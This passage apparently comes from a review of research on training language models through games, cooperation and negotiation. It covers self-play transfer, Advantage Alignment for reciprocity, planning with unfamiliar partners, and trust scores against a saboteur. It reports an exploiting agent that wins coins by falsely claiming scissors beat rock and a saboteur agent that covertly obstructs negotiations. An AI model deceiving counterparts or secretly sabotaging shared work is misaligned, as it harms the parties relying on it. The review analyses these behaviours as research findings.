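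Yuan and colleagues then used the trained models in two systems where several copies of a model work on mathematics and science questions. Two copies debate the answer in the first system, and the copies collaborate in the second. The table shows average scores over seven tests.

| Training | One copy alone | Debating copies | Collaborating copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
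| Noughts and crosses | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The researchers argue that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for collaboration. The two competitive games did help more with debate than Hanabi did, but the poker model did as well as the Hanabi model on collaboration, which doesn't fit the argument.

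There is some evidence that the copies worked together better. On one set of science questions, failures such as ignoring another copy's input or straying from the task became less common. But all the copies in these systems are supposed to share one goal, finding the right answer, so the scores don't show whether a model would share gains sensibly with someone who wanted something else.

### A learning opponent against a fixed one

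SPIRAL and MARSHAL both offer some evidence on whether a model benefits from training against an opponent that keeps learning. SPIRAL trained a model on poker against a fixed Gemini model. The model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its average reasoning score ended at 33.4%, slightly lower than before training. Self-play on the same game raised that score to 43.4%.

In Yuan and colleagues' version of this comparison, a model trained against a fixed expert at noughts and crosses did better at that game than the self-play model. On the larger version of Hanabi, it scored 12.2, while the self-play model scored 29.8. A poker model trained against a fixed expert scored exactly zero in all five other games, which suggests that it could no longer produce valid moves in them.

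These results strongly support self-play for skills that need to transfer, but each comparison used a single fixed opponent. A varied group of opponents might have prevented the same narrow habits.

### Why selfish learners stop cooperating

Training in which each player pursues only its own reward is most likely to cause harm in a social dilemma. Each player in such a game is tempted to act selfishly, but both do worse if both give in. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. These are the payoffs that Piche and colleagues used, with Alice's points first:

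| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice earns more in that round by defecting. The same is true for Bob, so two players who reason this way earn 1 point each instead of 3.

Repeated play makes cooperation worthwhile if the other player responds to it. Suppose Bob plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying Alice's last move. Over ten rounds, Alice earns 30 points if she always cooperates, but 14 if she always defects, because Bob defects from the second round on. She could earn 32 by defecting only in the last round, when Bob can no longer respond.

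The researchers' models did not learn this through standard reinforcement learning, which led them to play greedily and score 1 point per round in this game. Another of the researchers' games, Trust-and-Split, is closer to a real negotiation.

In each round of Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players each send one message, then each claim a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to the claims. The hands and claims become public before the next round, so a lie or a greedy claim can affect later rounds.

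The best policy for the pair is to reveal their hands truthfully and give every coin to whoever values it more. This earns 100 points per round, or 50 per player on average, since each holds the winning hand about half the time. If both claim everything, they get five coins each, and the average falls to 27.5 points per player. Models trained with standard reinforcement learning told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins, so an honesty score would not have detected the problem.

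### Making generosity conditional

The simplest remedy is to reward each player for the total points, as in *Deal or No Deal* at λ = 1. Piche and colleagues also tried this, and the resulting agents cooperated almost perfectly with each other. But training on a cooperative game had not prepared them for one in which interests conflict, and against selfish agents they earned 17.5 points while the other side earned 50.6.

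The researchers' preferred method, Advantage Alignment, keeps each agent's own reward but changes the credit for a move to

credit = A₁ + βγ × A₂ × P

A₁ is the agent's advantage, meaning how much better it did from this round onward than in other games with the same random draws. A₂ is the other player's advantage, measured the same way. P is the sum of the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones. β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ discounts later rewards.

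Suppose the agent loses 1 point by cooperating now and the other player gains 2, so A₁ is −1 and A₂ is 2. Suppose also that β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent has been doing well and P is 2, the credit is −1 + 0.45 × 2 × 2 = 0.8, and training makes cooperation more likely. If the agent has been doing badly and P is −2, the credit is −2.8, and training makes cooperation less likely. Agents therefore learn to cooperate when they have been treated well and to stop when they have been treated badly, much like a tit-for-tat player.

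The formula uses the other player's reward. This is easy to get in self-play, where the training program has access to both players' rewards, and the finished agent no longer needs it.

The table shows the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, over eight training runs. "Selfish" agents trained on their own reward, and "cooperative" agents trained on the total reward.

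| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, both sides | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a selfish agent, an Advantage Alignment agent earns only about one point less than another selfish agent would. When paired with a copy of itself, it earns much more than a selfish agent would, though less than a cooperative one.

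Two of the eight runs failed and produced greedy agents, which affects the averages. If those two agents earned 27.5 with copies of themselves, the six successful runs averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. The failures may also explain why Advantage Alignment seems to exploit cooperative partners. If the failed agents behaved like ordinary selfish ones, the six successful agents would have earned about 43 points with cooperative partners, and those partners would have earned about 44.

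### Can another learner exploit it?

Testing an agent against a fixed set of opponents may miss a weakness that another opponent could exploit. Piche and colleagues therefore trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. The new agents could not exploit it and learned to cooperate instead.

Two larger models were easier to exploit. When the frozen opponent was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. GPT-5 nano accepted the same false claim in a single training run. With higher reasoning effort, the opponent might well have caught such a simple lie.

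The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. Training against a store of earlier versions helped in one game, but without the extra credit term it did not prevent a return to greedy play in any game. The store adds variety to the opponents but doesn't change what each player is rewarded for.

Telling an untrained model to play tit for tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two splitting games, where the model must also judge which divisions count as cooperative. When the researchers applied Advantage Alignment with the Trust-and-Split settings to Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and the model's output became malformed. They did not pair agents from separate successful runs or test any with people, so it is unclear how well this form of reciprocity works with unfamiliar partners.

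### Planning around an unfamiliar partner

Jing, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, tested cooperation with strangers in Overcooked, the game about a shared kitchen. Their agent, DTPAgent, has no training on the game and plans each action as follows:

1. A language model predicts the partner's next action from examples of what that partner has done so far.
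2. Another instance of the model predicts how the kitchen will change and what reward the players will get.
3. The program picks the agent's next action at random and repeats the predictions until the simulated game ends.
4. After ten such rollouts for each action it could take now, the agent chooses the action with the best single rollout.

The partners were either networks that imitate human players or agents built with other methods. Across five kitchens, DTPAgent generally scored higher than agents trained through self-play or with a population of partners, and higher than other language model agents, including one that reasons about its partner's beliefs without simulating the game. The experiments used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

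DTPAgent predicted its partner's next action correctly 50–62% of the time, depending on the kitchen. When Jing and colleagues replaced these predictions with random guesses, accuracy dropped to about 17% and scores fell significantly. Scores generally rose as the number of rollouts increased from 1 to 20, but the extra rollouts required considerably more computation. Scores also varied by position. For example, in the Forced Coordination kitchen, the agent averaged 108 in one position and 54 in the other.

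These results suggest that search helps an agent play with unfamiliar partners in a cooperative game, although networks that imitate people are only a substitute for real people. The method would need changes before it could be used for bargaining, because it scores each action by its best rollout. In Overcooked, this mostly rewards actions that leave the agent good options later, and the partner has no reason to spoil those options, as a bargaining opponent might.

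In a negotiation, the same rule would make the agent far too optimistic. Suppose the other side would accept a demand for 9 points 30% of the time. At least one of ten rollouts would then include an acceptance 97% of the time, and the agent would value the demand at 9 points. If the agent can make only one offer, the demand is worth 2.7 points on average. Averaging the rollouts, as Lewis and colleagues did, avoids this mistake. Jing and colleagues leave mixed-motive games and larger groups to future work.

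### Five parties and a saboteur

In a group of more than two, negotiators also have to decide whose objections to take seriously. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row, each with five issues. A proposal passes if four agents accept it. One agent secretly tries to make every negotiation fail and disguises its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. Every project has at least one deal acceptable to the four honest agents, who could pass it without the saboteur.

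After each project, the agents give each other private trust scores between 0 and 1. Only these scores carry over to the next project. The researchers compared three ways of setting them. In the beta reputation system, an agent counts good and bad signs in the transcript, and a formula turns the counts into a score. In its simplest form this is

trust = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

so three good signs and one bad one give 0.67. The full version also makes old evidence fade. The alternatives are a fixed rubric, with measures such as how often a party casts the deciding vote against a deal, and criteria that the model chooses for itself.

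The agents were good at spotting the saboteur. In groups with two honest hard bargainers, they gave it the lowest trust score in 82.5–100% of assessments by the fifth project. But the scores alone did not significantly raise the agreement rate with any method.

The researchers then added instructions on how to use trust when proposing and voting. They also replayed the scores from the runs without instructions, to separate the effect of using the scores better from the effect of having better scores. The table shows how often groups of Grok 4.1 Fast agents with one honest hard bargainer reached agreement.

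| How agents set trust | Scores only | Same scores, with instructions | New scores, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Fixed rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Without trust scores or instructions, these groups agreed 45.5% of the time. The same scores that had brought no benefit therefore helped a great deal once the agents knew how to use them. The researchers call the unused value the "trust-agreement gap". It resembles the result in the car sale, where agents knew each other's priorities but used that knowledge badly.

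Part of the gap may have another cause. Two of the three scores-only groups did worse than groups with no scores, so some of the later improvement only made up for that. Agreement also rose to 55.5% with instructions and random scores, although that rise could be due to chance. Accurate scores still seem to matter, because agreement was at least 12.5 points higher with the replayed scores than when every score stayed at 0.5.

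The agents' private reasoning shows two ways they failed to benefit from what they knew. Some rejected an acceptable deal from a trusted party because they hoped for a better one. Others expected the saboteur to vote no and wrongly concluded that the deal would fail "regardless of my vote", even though four votes were enough and theirs could have been the fourth. A short program that counts the votes still needed could prevent the second error.

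The benefit of instructions varied with the group and the model. With two hard bargainers, replaying the same scores with instructions raised Grok's agreement rate by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur very accurately when it chose its own criteria, but instructions barely changed how often it reached a deal. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini agreed about 95% of the time without any trust scores, although GPT-5.4-Mini sometimes accepted deals below its own minimum. That left little room for improvement, so a harder game would be needed to tell whether these two models also leave useful knowledge about their partners unused.
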